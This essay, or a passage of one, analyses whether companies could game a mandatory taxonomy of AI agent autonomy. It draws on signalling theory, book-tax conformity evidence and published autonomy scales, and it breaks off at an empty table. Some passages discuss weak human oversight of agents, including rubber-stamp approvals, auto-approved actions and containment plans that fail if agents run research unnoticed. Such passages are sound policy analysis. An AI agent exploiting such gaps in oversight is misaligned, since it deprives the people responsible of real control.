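# Could a disclosure taxonomy of AI agent autonomy survive strategic mislabeling?

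## What would be disclosed, to whom, and how it can be mislabeled

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. It is usually built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text, which selects the next tool based on the situation. Companies now sell agents that write software and handle customer complaints, and regulators, investors and buyers want to know how independently these agents act and how much they can access or change. A disclosure taxonomy would require companies to report this information in a fixed set of defined categories. But companies have reasons to prefer some answers to others, so the taxonomy's usefulness depends on what they would have to report, who would read it, and how a report can mislead.

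OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for engineers, gives the example of an online shop customer who asks about a recent purchase. One agent sorts the message and hands the conversation to another, which has tools for tracking orders and starting refunds. The model then decides, without a script, whether to look up the order, what to ask the customer and whether a refund is warranted.

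An outsider would want to know how autonomous this refund agent is and, separately, what it has access to. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Access is what it can reach and change, such as order records, customer accounts or payments. If the shop takes away the refund tool, the agent can still work all night unsupervised, but it can't move any money. If the shop gives the tool back, adds every customer's payment details and has a clerk confirm each step, the agent has more access but less autonomy.

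Autonomy and access also vary separately in real use. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to score 998,481 tool calls from customers' systems from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for the harm a mistake could do. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Risk is only a rough stand-in for access, and these are a model's estimates, but ranking the two jobs on a single scale would mislead either readers concerned with autonomy or those concerned with risk. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on agents in consumer finance, describes a problem with access alone, in which firms ran agents on service accounts with far more permissions than any one task required. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*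 (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report, on separate axes, how automated their own research is and what the agents doing it may use without human approval.

### What counts as an agent

Before a company can report its agents, it has to know which of its products are agents, and there is no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by their independence from the user. Anthropic's definition, in *Building effective agents*, depends on whether the model or the surrounding code chooses the steps; if the code does, Anthropic calls the system a "workflow". Anthropic then adopted a third, much broader definition for its 2026 measurements.

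The differences are easiest to see with two versions of the refund system. In the scripted version, ordinary code fixes the order of events (read the message, look up the order, have the model call the refund tool) and no person watches. In the supervised version, the model picks every step and a clerk confirms each one. On a plain reading, the definitions sort them like this:

| Definition | Scripted, unwatched | Model-directed, clerk confirms |
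|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" | Agent | Doubtful, given "independently" |
| Anthropic, for engineers: LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" | Workflow, not an agent | Agent |
| Anthropic, for research: an AI system with tools that let it take actions | Agent | Agent |

OpenAI's guide also excludes applications in which the model does not control the workflow, which would rule out the scripted version. A company could still include it by quoting only the headline sentence.

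The wording also varies by audience. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, written for business readers, describes agents that "take action autonomously", a phrase that leaves out the engineers' distinction. Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's piece of the same name, complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Willison's running collection of definitions includes a May 2026 remark by Boris Mann that boasting of "11 AI agents" conveys about as much as boasting of 11 spreadsheets. Disclosing only the number of agents would therefore be almost useless.

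### Categories, free text and labels

Companies already publish a good deal about their agents in their own words, but Pistillo and colleagues show that each chooses its own metrics and when to report them. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that the model does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. OpenAI has reported that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Both figures may be accurate, but nobody can tell from them which company has handed over more work to agents, because Anthropic's is a share of work sorted by how closely people direct it, while OpenAI's is a volume of agent labour relative to human labour.

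Fixed categories would make the two comparable. The usual precedent is driving automation. "Self-driving" covered everything from driver assistance to high autonomy until the engineering body SAE defined six levels. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) credits those levels with giving users, manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language. That praise comes from researchers who want to copy the scheme for their own field, and it doesn't show whether carmakers reported their levels honestly.

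Categories also let lawmakers attach consequences automatically, such as requiring an outside audit for every agent that makes payments without human approval. Such a rule would be harder to write if companies only described their agents in their own words. Article 14(3) of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to increase with a system's level of autonomy, as *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* explains, but it doesn't define the levels, so the amount of oversight required remains a matter of judgment. Defined levels would leave less to judgment, but they would also give a company something specific to gain from being classified one level lower.

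A disclosure category only describes a product, while a quality label, such as an organic seal on food, shows the buyer that the product has met a standard worth meeting. "No person approves this agent's steps" is good news if the agent sends meeting reminders and alarming if it prescribes drugs. Readers do not reliably distinguish categories from labels. The EU wrote its fund categories for disclosure, but the market ended up using them as labels. A single category for agents could serve as two opposite labels, since an investor may read high autonomy as "advanced" and a safety official may read it as "dangerous".

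### Who would read the reports

Securities regulators would use the categories to check what companies tell investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does this without categories, under general rules against misleading statements. Mayme Donohue, a securities lawyer who reviewed the agency's record for 2025, notes that its staff wrote to companies asking for more detail on the actual operational role of their AI, and that its examiners planned to review claims about AI capabilities for accuracy in 2026. An advisory committee has proposed that companies define what they mean by "AI". If companies also filed a standard autonomy level, an examiner could compare it with what they say on earnings calls.

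AI safety regulators need the same fact to judge when to step in and whether their emergency plans would work. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a containment plan that assumes people run a company's research. The plan might fail if agents already run the research from end to end and a threat spreads before any employee notices. Some governments are seeking powers that would depend on this kind of information. The proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

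Investors mostly care about money. A refund agent saves far less in wages if a clerk must approve each payment, so a company whose agent works without approval can hope for a higher valuation.

Customers, including businesses that buy agents from other businesses, have to decide how many people should oversee an agent and which accounts it can access, and they often guess badly. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

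### What the law requires now

Several regimes require or commit developers of the most advanced models to disclose information about them. Pistillo and colleagues point to California's SB 53, under which large developers publish safety frameworks; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, whose signatories have agreed to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. None of these prescribes a common scale of autonomy. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims while relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. This may change, as California's Government Operations Agency recommended on 16 November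 2026 that reporting along the lines of the automation levels Anthropic already publishes voluntarily be mandatory. That is still only a recommendation, and it concerns AI companies' own research, not the refund agents they sell.

### Agent washing

Lawyers call part of this problem AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a company uses or what its AI can do. The term is modelled on greenwashing (inflated claims about environmental or social merit). Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026), a note the law firm published in March, applies the idea to agents and describes two forms.

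One form of mislabeling is overstatement. A company may advertise an agent that is really scripted automation, a search tool that summarizes results, or a process in which employees make the decisions. Or the agent is real, but the company exaggerates how widely it uses it, how much revenue it brings in or how well it works without help. Debevoise argues that such claims carry more legal risk than vaguer talk about AI because outsiders can test them. It is hard to disprove that an agent "assists with analysis", but a plaintiff or journalist can check the claim that it "executes trades" against its failure rates and the number of people involved.

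The other form is understated risk. The company does use agents for important work, but omits weak controls, security holes or missing records from its disclosure to make the deployment look more mature than it is.

This second form differs from understated autonomy. Debevoise has in mind a company that tells investors its agents are both powerful and safe. The firm's analysis deals with securities disclosure, so it does not cover a company that tells a safety regulator its agents are barely autonomous. The firm's main remedy is for each company to write an internal taxonomy that separates automation, generative assistance, tool-using copilots and genuine agents. That should make one company's statements consistent with each other but not with a competitor's, so it does not solve the problem of comparison.

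### Three ways to mislabel

Strategic mislabeling means choosing a category for its effect on the reader rather than its accuracy. Companies can do it in three ways, and each needs a different defence.

**The shop can make a false statement**, reporting that a clerk approves every refund when no clerk does. The definition is not at fault here. Someone has to find and punish the lie, which requires access to records and a penalty large enough to deter lying.

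**A true statement under a convenient reading of the definition.** Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, show how widely true statements about the same agent can differ. Claude works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but the 99.9th percentile had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Anthropic published both numbers together. A less candid company with the same data could give investors the 45-minute figure and a regulator the 45-second one, and both statements would be true.

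Companies can misreport human approval in a similar way. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so a form that asked only about defaults would get the answer "human approval required". Yet among users who have run around 750 sessions, more than 40% of sessions run with every action approved automatically. Even a person who reviews each proposal may not add much. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which experimenters secretly assigned participants' AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Punishment is little use against a company that interprets a question to suit itself, because the company can show that it answered the question. The defence is to draft more specific questions, such as what share of actions a person examined last quarter and what share that person refused.

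**A company can change its product solely to alter its category.** It then reports accurately on the changed product. For example, the shop could add a confirmation button that clerks press without reading. If the form has a line for agents that can pay out more than $100, the shop could cap each refund at $99 and let the agent issue several. It could also split the agent into two, each with half of the permissions, that together can do everything the original did.

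Motive is very hard to prove in such cases because honest engineers make the same changes. OpenAI recommends splitting an agent when its instructions grow too tangled or its tools overlap, and a spending cap is a sensible precaution for any company. A regulator would do better to ignore motive and look at what the change did. The lower autonomy level is accurate if clerks now turn down some refunds, but not if they approve thousands in a row at two seconds each, because the agent is then as autonomous as it was before the approval button was added.

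## Why companies label up for investors and down for regulators

Whether a company uses any of these tricks depends on how much it gains from a false category. Suppose a company's refund agent is actually at level 3 on an autonomy scale of 1 to 5. Investors add $4 million to the company's value for each level it claims. Each level it reports to the regulator adds $3 million in compliance costs, such as audits and staff to monitor the agent.

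If the company files separate reports, it tells investors its agent is level 5, which brings in an extra 2 × $4 million = $8 million. It tells the regulator the agent is level 1, which saves 2 × $3 million = $6 million. Mislabeling therefore earns it $14 million more than accurate reporting would. The scheme works as long as the two audiences don't compare what they were told, as when Tesla sold "Full Self-Driving" to drivers and described it to a California regulator as driver assistance.

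Now suppose the law allows only one public label, which investors and the regulator both use. Claiming 5 still brings $8 million from investors, but it adds $6 million in duties, so the gain shrinks to $2 million. Claiming 1 would save $6 million in duties but lose $8 million from investors. The company still has a reason to overstate, but a much weaker one.

A smaller fine is also enough to deter lying when the gain is smaller. If inspectors catch a false label 10% of the time, a company that keeps its gains even when caught and cares only about the average outcome will lie until the fine reaches ten times the gain. That fine is $140 million with separate reports and $20 million with one label, a difference that matters if courts and agencies rarely impose fines as large as $140 million.

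The single label does so well here because the premium and the duties nearly cancel. With an investor premium of $8 million per level and duties of only $1 million, it hardly helps:

| | Premium $4m, duties $3m | Premium $8m, duties $1m |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with separate reports (claims 5 and 1) | 8 + 6 = $14m | 16 + 2 = $18m |
| Gain with one public label (claims 5) | 8 − 6 = $2m | 16 − 2 = $14m |
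| Fine that deters, separate reports | $140m | $180m |
| Fine that deters, one label | $20m | $140m |

If *p* is the premium per level and *d* the duty cost, this company gains 2*p* + 2*d* by mislabeling in separate reports and 2*p* − 2*d* by mislabeling with a single label, as long as *p* is larger than *d*. A single label therefore reduces the gain from mislabeling by 4*d*, which is a small reduction where duties are light.

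The direction of the lie can change too. In the first case the regulator used to see a 1 and now sees a 5, so it imposes duties that the agent doesn't need. That is wasteful, but it is probably the safer mistake. If the figures were the other way round, with a premium of $3 million and duties of $4 million, the company would put a 1 on its single label and the regulator would underestimate the agent again. (Real duties often start at one particular level, which gives companies a reason to crowd just below it.)

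A regulator could get much of the same benefit by keeping separate reports and comparing them. A 5 in an investor presentation is easy to spot beside a 1 in a regulatory filing, and at a 70% chance of detection, a $20 million fine cancels the expected $14 million gain. The comparison is less useful if the company can defend both numbers under different readings of the definition.

### Why an unchecked label conveys so little

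The example assumes that investors believe the label, but they would soon stop. With a premium of $4 million and duties of $3 million, any company whose true level is below 5 gains by claiming 5. Once every company claims level 5, investors can't use the label to tell companies apart, so they have no reason to pay a premium for it.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make, unverifiable and non-binding. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and the two want somewhat different things, the speaker can't credibly convey an exact figure. At most, the speaker can credibly report which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

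Suppose an agent's true autonomy lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Investors want an accurate estimate, and the company wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. Companies would not report exact values honestly. A company at 0.5 would report 0.6, investors would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more. Honest reporting can survive with two broad categories, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. Investors who hear "low" estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" estimate 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to switch. Companies below 0.3 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high", so everyone reports honestly. When the company's bias is as large as 0.1, no division into three categories keeps reports honest.

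A five-level scale that nobody enforces may therefore carry only two levels' worth of information. Crawford and Sobel also showed that the listener does better as the two sides' interests get closer, provided they settle on the most informative arrangement available. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything when interests are identical, but talk is worthless when they are directly opposed. Talk is nearly as worthless when a company always wants the highest label, because investors know it would say "5" whatever the truth was.

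### When silence counts as bad news

Disclosure looks more informative if companies can stay silent but can't lie, because readers can check whatever they disclose. Readers can then infer that a silent company has something to hide. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this second line of theory to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

Suppose there are equal numbers of companies at each of the five levels, all hoping to impress investors, and none has disclosed its level. Investors assume the average, 3, so the companies at 4 and 5 prove their levels. Investors then know that the silent companies are at 1, 2 or 3 and assume 2, so the companies at 3 disclose. The average for the rest drops to 1.5, the companies at 2 disclose, and any company still silent must be at 1. Economists call this unraveling. With a regulator worried about autonomy, the order reverses, and a silent company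 must be at 5. If unraveling worked reliably, nobody would need to make disclosure compulsory.

This process easily fails to reveal every company's level, for example when proof costs too much. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million and each level is still worth $4 million. Companies at level 5 pay for the audit because it lifts them two levels above the assumed average, which earns them $8 million. The average for the silent companies then falls to 2.5, so companies at level 4 disclose too, gaining $6 million. The remaining companies average 2, and a company at level 3 would have to pay $5 million to gain $4 million, so levels 1, 2 and 3 remain indistinguishable.

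Readers also have to know that the company has the information. A company that never logged how often its clerks stepped in can truthfully say it doesn't know the figure, and investors can't distinguish it from one that checked its logs and withheld the figure because it looked bad. Some readers won't notice that the figure is missing, or will assume it is about average.

A company's silence about autonomy is also harder to interpret than silence about most other things companies disclose. Readers can count silence against a company only if they know what it would want to hide. A company that publishes no autonomy level may be hiding a low one from investors or a high one from regulators, so neither audience can safely assume the worst. A law could solve this by treating an undisclosed level as level 5 when it assigns duties, and by barring the company from claiming any level to investors.

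*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum. A compulsory form backed by fines falls between them, because a company can lie on it but risks a fine. That risk depends on how well someone checks the answers.

### One statement, two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines what changes when two listeners with different stakes hear the same statement. One of its examples is a firm that wants a high bond rating from rating agencies and low wage demands from its union. In private, the firm would always tell the agencies that business is good and the union that business is bad, so neither should believe it. When the firm makes one public statement to both, a claim that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, so the statement may become credible, an effect Farrell and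 Gibbons call mutual discipline.

People who argue for a single label tend to skip the condition that "may" depends on. In their model there are two possible truths. Let *v* be what the speaker gains when the first audience believes the truth rather than the lie, and *w* the same for the second audience. A public statement is credible only if *v* + *w* is at least zero under both possible truths.

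If the autonomy scale has only two categories, "supervised" and "autonomous", and the premium and duties remain $4 million and $3 million, a company whose agent is autonomous gains $1 million by labeling it honestly, because the premium from investors exceeds the cost of the duties. A company whose agent is supervised loses $1 million by labeling it honestly, because it gives up the $4 million premium and saves only $3 million in duties. The second company therefore lies, and both claim "autonomous". The single label fails even though it cuts the gain from lying to $1 million.

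The label becomes credible if a false claim is worth less than a true one. Suppose customers try out the supervised agent and notice clerks approving every step, so the company can collect only $2 million of the premium. Honesty now totals −2 + 3 = +1 for the supervised company as well, so both companies report truthfully, although each would still lie to one audience if it could report to each privately. A single label therefore needs a check that depends on the truth, such as customer trials or inspections. Without one, the two opposing incentives are the same for every company, so every company favors the same label.

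Farrell and Gibbons point out that taxes don't quite fit their model, because a tax bill depends directly on the profit a firm reports and not only on what the tax office believes. Duties that attach automatically to an autonomy level also depend directly on what the company reports. This is an advantage because they cost the company money even if the regulator thinks every label is inflated.

Their tax example also suggests that firms tend to put investors ahead of the tax authorities. In the inflation of the 1970s, US firms could have cut their taxes by assuming, in their accounts, that they sold their newest and most expensive inventory first. That would also have lowered their reported profits, and many firms were reluctant to switch, which puzzled economists. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the firms wanted investors to see high profits.

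Public disclosure can also make a company less honest. If a company would be honest with one audience in private but has a strong enough reason to deceive the other, it won't be honest with either when it has to address both at once. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give the example of a reference letter, which may be less candid if its subject will read it. Similarly, a company might admit to a safety regulator in confidence that its agent has been skipping approval steps, but say nothing if its shareholders would see the same report.

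In the two-truth model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately is always honest with both together. This guarantee doesn't extend to longer scales. In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) added a third type of speaker and found cases in which the speaker can convey information privately but no public statement is credible. A five-level scale has even more types. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the speaker and the first. These results favour publishing only the category label and reporting failures and near misses through a confidential channel.

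### Company profits as a test of the single label

Governments have tried something close to a single label for profits. A US company calculates its profit once under accounting rules for shareholders (book income) and again under tax law for the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS (taxable income). Plesko notes in *Estimates of the Magnitude of Financial and Tax Reporting Conflicts* that people generally view higher reported earnings favourably, while higher taxable income can mean more tax.

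Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin (2016), in *Book-tax Conformity and Capital Structure*, recount that book income rose from about 1.25 times taxable income in the early 1990s to more than 1.8 times in the late 1990s. The tax code allows deductions that accounting rules don't, so a gap doesn't prove dishonesty, but critics suspected companies of inflating the income they reported to investors and shrinking the income they reported to tax authorities. Some proposed "book-tax conformity", which means merging the two calculations or bringing them closer together. Hanlon (2021), in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms*, quotes the journalist Alan Murray, who argued in 2002 that under such a system executives who overstated profits would pay more tax, while those who understated them would suffer along with their shareholders. The refund-agent example follows the same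 reasoning.

A 1986 tax reform made it possible to test part of the idea. Some listed companies had been using the cash method for tax, which counts income when the money arrives, and the accrual method for shareholder reports, which counts income when the company earns it. Congress required those with more than $5 million in revenue to use the accrual method for tax too. The rules for shareholder reports stayed the same, so any change in those reports probably came from the companies' own choices.

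Hanlon describes a 1997 study in which Guenther, Maydew and Nutter found that the companies that switched began to postpone income in their shareholder accounts, which also reduced their tax. This could have been an improvement if the companies had been exaggerating their income before.

Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, tested whether the new profit figures were more honest by measuring how closely share returns followed changes in profit. If the figures were more honest, investors should have relied on them more. Instead, returns followed profit less closely than before, compared with companies that the change didn't affect.

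Before the reform, the coefficient linking profit changes to returns was 0.76 for the comparison companies and 1.71 higher for the companies that later switched. After the reform, the switching companies' coefficient fell by 1.74 relative to the comparison group, slightly more than the original gap. Blaylock and colleagues repeated the calculation with 53 of the same 56 switching companies and got a fall of 1.75, so their result is more a check on the arithmetic than new evidence.

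Hanlon's explanation is that managers use their discretion over accounts partly to share what they know about the business. Once reporting good news early raises the tax bill, they hold some of that news back. Shareholders seem to have demanded higher returns to make up for the lost information. Blaylock and colleagues estimate that the return investors required on the switching companies' shares rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to other companies, from 14.4%. The switching companies turned to borrowing, and their debt as a share of market value rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to the others. Lenders, who mainly care whether a company can repay, did not charge significantly more.

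This is a small sample from the 1980s, and the same reform cut the corporate tax rate from 46% to 34%, although the comparison companies faced that cut too. The reform also only moved the two profit figures closer together, and merging them fully might lose more information. *Evidence for the Possible Information Loss of Conforming Book Income* (Hanlon, Laplante and Shevlin, 2005) examined what investors would lose if one of the figures disappeared. According to Hanlon's later review, the paper's estimates of taxable income contained roughly half as much information as book income.

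International comparisons give conflicting results. Tang (2015), in *Does Book-Tax Conformity Deter Opportunistic Book and Tax Reporting?*, studied 16,739 firms in 32 countries and found less manipulation of profits and less tax avoidance where conformity was higher. Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin, using a different measure of conformity, had found more manipulation in such countries. Hanlon judges the evidence on manipulation to be mixed, but thinks most studies agree that profits become less informative as conformity rises. Because countries differ in many other ways, the 1986 comparison seems the better guide to cause, even though it is small.

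For autonomy levels, how much information investors are likely to lose depends on how much judgment the definition leaves to the company. If a company has to decide whether its agent has "substantial" independence, and a higher level brings regulatory duties, it will lean towards a lower level and investors will learn less than they did before. Asking companies specifically what their clerks examined would limit that loss.

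### When the cost of overstating is too small

Conformity can also fail because companies barely react to it. From 1987 to 1989, a US minimum tax effectively charged the companies it covered 10% of the amount by which their book income exceeded their taxable income. Five early studies concluded that companies reported lower profits in response. Hanlon cites a later calculation by Dharmapala, based on one of those studies, that reported profits fell by 17% in a year.

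Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, disputes this. Earlier researchers had identified the affected companies by their unusually low tax rates, which usually went with an unusually large gap between the two incomes. Unusual gaps tend to shrink in later years anyway. Richmond measured this shrinkage in years before the tax existed and subtracted it. The estimated elasticity, which measures how strongly reported profit responds to the tax, fell from 1.65 to −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.56). The data covered 845 companies, more than twice as many as any earlier study.

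Richmond's explanation is that companies have strong reasons, unrelated to tax, to show investors a high profit. Only companies with weaker reasons, such as those that gave their managers less performance-linked pay, appeared to avoid the tax, and Richmond calls that evidence suggestive. This looks like the case with a premium of $8 million and duties of $1 million. Fraud cases fit the pattern too. According to Hanlon, companies that committed accounting fraud paid an average of 11 cents in tax on each dollar of profit they had made up.

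If Richmond is right, a weak duty does less damage to what investors learn than the 1986 study suggests, but it also does little to stop overstatement. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern different provisions and different companies. But they leave little room in designing a single autonomy label, because duties heavy enough to discourage exaggeration may also make honest companies report less.

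Congress returned to the idea in 2022 with a 15% minimum tax on the adjusted book income of corporations that average more than $1 billion a year. Andrew Belnap and Jeffrey Hoopes report in Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026) that official forecasters expected the tax to raise over $34 billion in 2024. Public filings for that year showed only 15 companies paying it, five of which accounted for $572 million. They acknowledge that filings give a very incomplete picture. They also surveyed about 60 corporate tax professionals, of whom 60% said the tax hadn't changed their company's tax planning and 23% said planning had increased. Tax professionals may dislike the tax, but their answers agree with the filings.

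The tax applies to an adjusted profit figure, and the IRS's *Additional Interim Guidance Regarding the Application of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (2026) adds adjustments for repairs, research spending, and film and television production, among others, to those in earlier notices. Each may be reasonable, and companies had asked for several of them, but each also moves the taxed figure further from the profit that shareholders see. If regulators let companies discount certain tools or kinds of approval when they work out their duties, the autonomy level used for regulation could likewise differ from the unadjusted one that investors see.

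A company that must file a single label can also contradict it when speaking to investors. Hanlon expects that under full conformity managers would report a low profit, openly say they did so to save tax, and present a separate "pro forma" figure to investors as the real one. An AI company could similarly file its agent as level 2 and then tell investors on an earnings call that it works unsupervised. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover earnings calls, advertising and sales presentations as well as the form.

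## Scales of agent autonomy and what each one measures

Readers learn very little from a company's filing that its agent is level 2 until the law specifies which fact separates level 2 from level 3. Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of a company's own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Most recent scales for AI agents have about five levels, but they measure different things. Depending on the scale, the level reflects what the user has to do, what the agent can do, who controlled the agent when it caused harm, or what its owner has permitted it to do.

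### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each level is a role for the user, and each role requires certain controls in the product.

| Level and role | What the user does | Controls the product needs | Examples, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only when called or approved | Microsoft Copilot |
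| 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | User and agent can hand control to each other | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3, consultant | Gives advice and preferences when asked | Ways to give feedback beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5, observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off-switch and nothing else | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

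The paper describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time, to show that the level is a design choice. The user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user finds the reports and the agent summarizes them on request. At level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself, stops when it needs a password, and asks the user to confirm the format of the final report. At level 5, it delivers the report without asking the user for anything.

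Feng and colleagues' scale suits disclosure because much of the evidence that determines an agent's level is visible in the product. Anyone with an account can see whether there is a button for taking over from the agent. Level 4 is harder to determine because someone has to decide which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues leave that question open, along with how to stop users from approving things they haven't read.

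Feng and colleagues define an agent's level by how much user involvement the developer designed in, but their proposed test measures how much help the agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it fails, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it passes. The result also depends on the tasks, so an agent that rates level 5 on easy errands might rate level 3 on harder ones. A company that ran its own test could pick tasks that gave the level it wanted, although Feng and colleagues would have a third party run the tests before issuing an "autonomy certificate".

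### The tasks an agent can do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted their scale from the driving-automation levels. It runs from A.0 to A.5 and refers to the agent's "principal", the person or organization it works for:

- A.0: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it can do one task automatically, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
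- A.2: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take over.
- A.3: it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions.
- A.4: it does every task alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others.
- A.5: it does every task without oversight.

These levels combine how much the agent can do with how closely someone must watch it. The phrase "most tasks" also requires a list of tasks. That list is fairly easy to write for driving, which consists mainly of steering, accelerating and braking, but there is no agreed list for office work. Lassiter and Bent list this scale as one of many that rely on capability benchmarks. A better model could therefore move an agent up the scale even if its owner supervised it as closely as before.

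The level numbers don't match those on Feng and colleagues' user-role scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on the market, treats A.3 as equivalent to level 2 on that scale. The top levels also differ. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the Index places some commercial agents at level 5. Both claims can be true, because A.5 requires an agent that can do everything, while level 5 can describe an agent that does one routine job and that its user cannot steer.

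### Who was in control

Smakman, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, designed a scale to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. They borrowed the idea from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shifts criminal liability away from the person inside a car for how the car behaves while driving itself.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, classifies agents by the range of their functions, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach. The scale thus combines autonomy and access in one number, although the two vary separately. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes level 1 as an agent that needs an instruction for every action and level 5 as one that operates with no human oversight. It places OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people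 control through messaging apps, at up to level 4, where an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish.

Interface expects liability to rest mainly with users at levels 1 to 3 and to move away from them at levels 4 and 5. Its summary puts the start of this shift at level 3, so even this boundary is blurred. It also considers strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. That might apply at level 5, and at level 4 if built-in checks such as sign-off for transactions don't reduce the risk enough.

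The developer therefore wants its agent labeled level 3, while a business that uses the agent prefers level 4 or 5, where the business carries less blame. Interface worries that users who feel protected will deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. But the conflict could help keep labels accurate, since each side has a reason to dispute a label that suits the other. A court would still need a way to measure the levels, which Interface calls a key challenge.

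### Permission and capability

ExxonMobil staff wrote a scale for the company's own reviews of AI projects. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each system one level for capability and another for permission because, as with employees, being able to do something is different from having authority to do it.

| Level | What the system can do (capability, C) | What the company lets it do (allowed autonomy, A) |
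|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Perform single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that people define | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Act within goals and limits, with no approval of individual steps |
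| 5 | Run a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions within a policy |

At A3 (unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3), each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage.

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its allowed autonomy. They then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

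Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work at level 4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems need. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at level 3, but it may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down a well.

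The data-repair system also suggests a way to handle companies that split an agent to lower its category. Each of its component agents is only C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair. Under a disclosure rule, a refund agent that a shop has split in two could likewise be rated as one system.

With two levels, a company can quote whichever one it likes. It could tell investors that its system is a 4 and a regulator that it is a 3, and both numbers would come from the same honest assessment. A form that used this scale would have to show both numbers to every reader.

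### One browser agent on every scale

Suppose a company sells a browser agent that does people's shopping. A user asks it to buy a cheap dishwasher. With nobody watching, the agent searches several shops, compares models, opens an account, fills the basket and enters the user's address. It then shows the total and waits for the user to click before it pays.

None of these papers classifies this exact agent, but their definitions support the following readings:

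| Scale | Plain reading | Reading for a regulator | Reading for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
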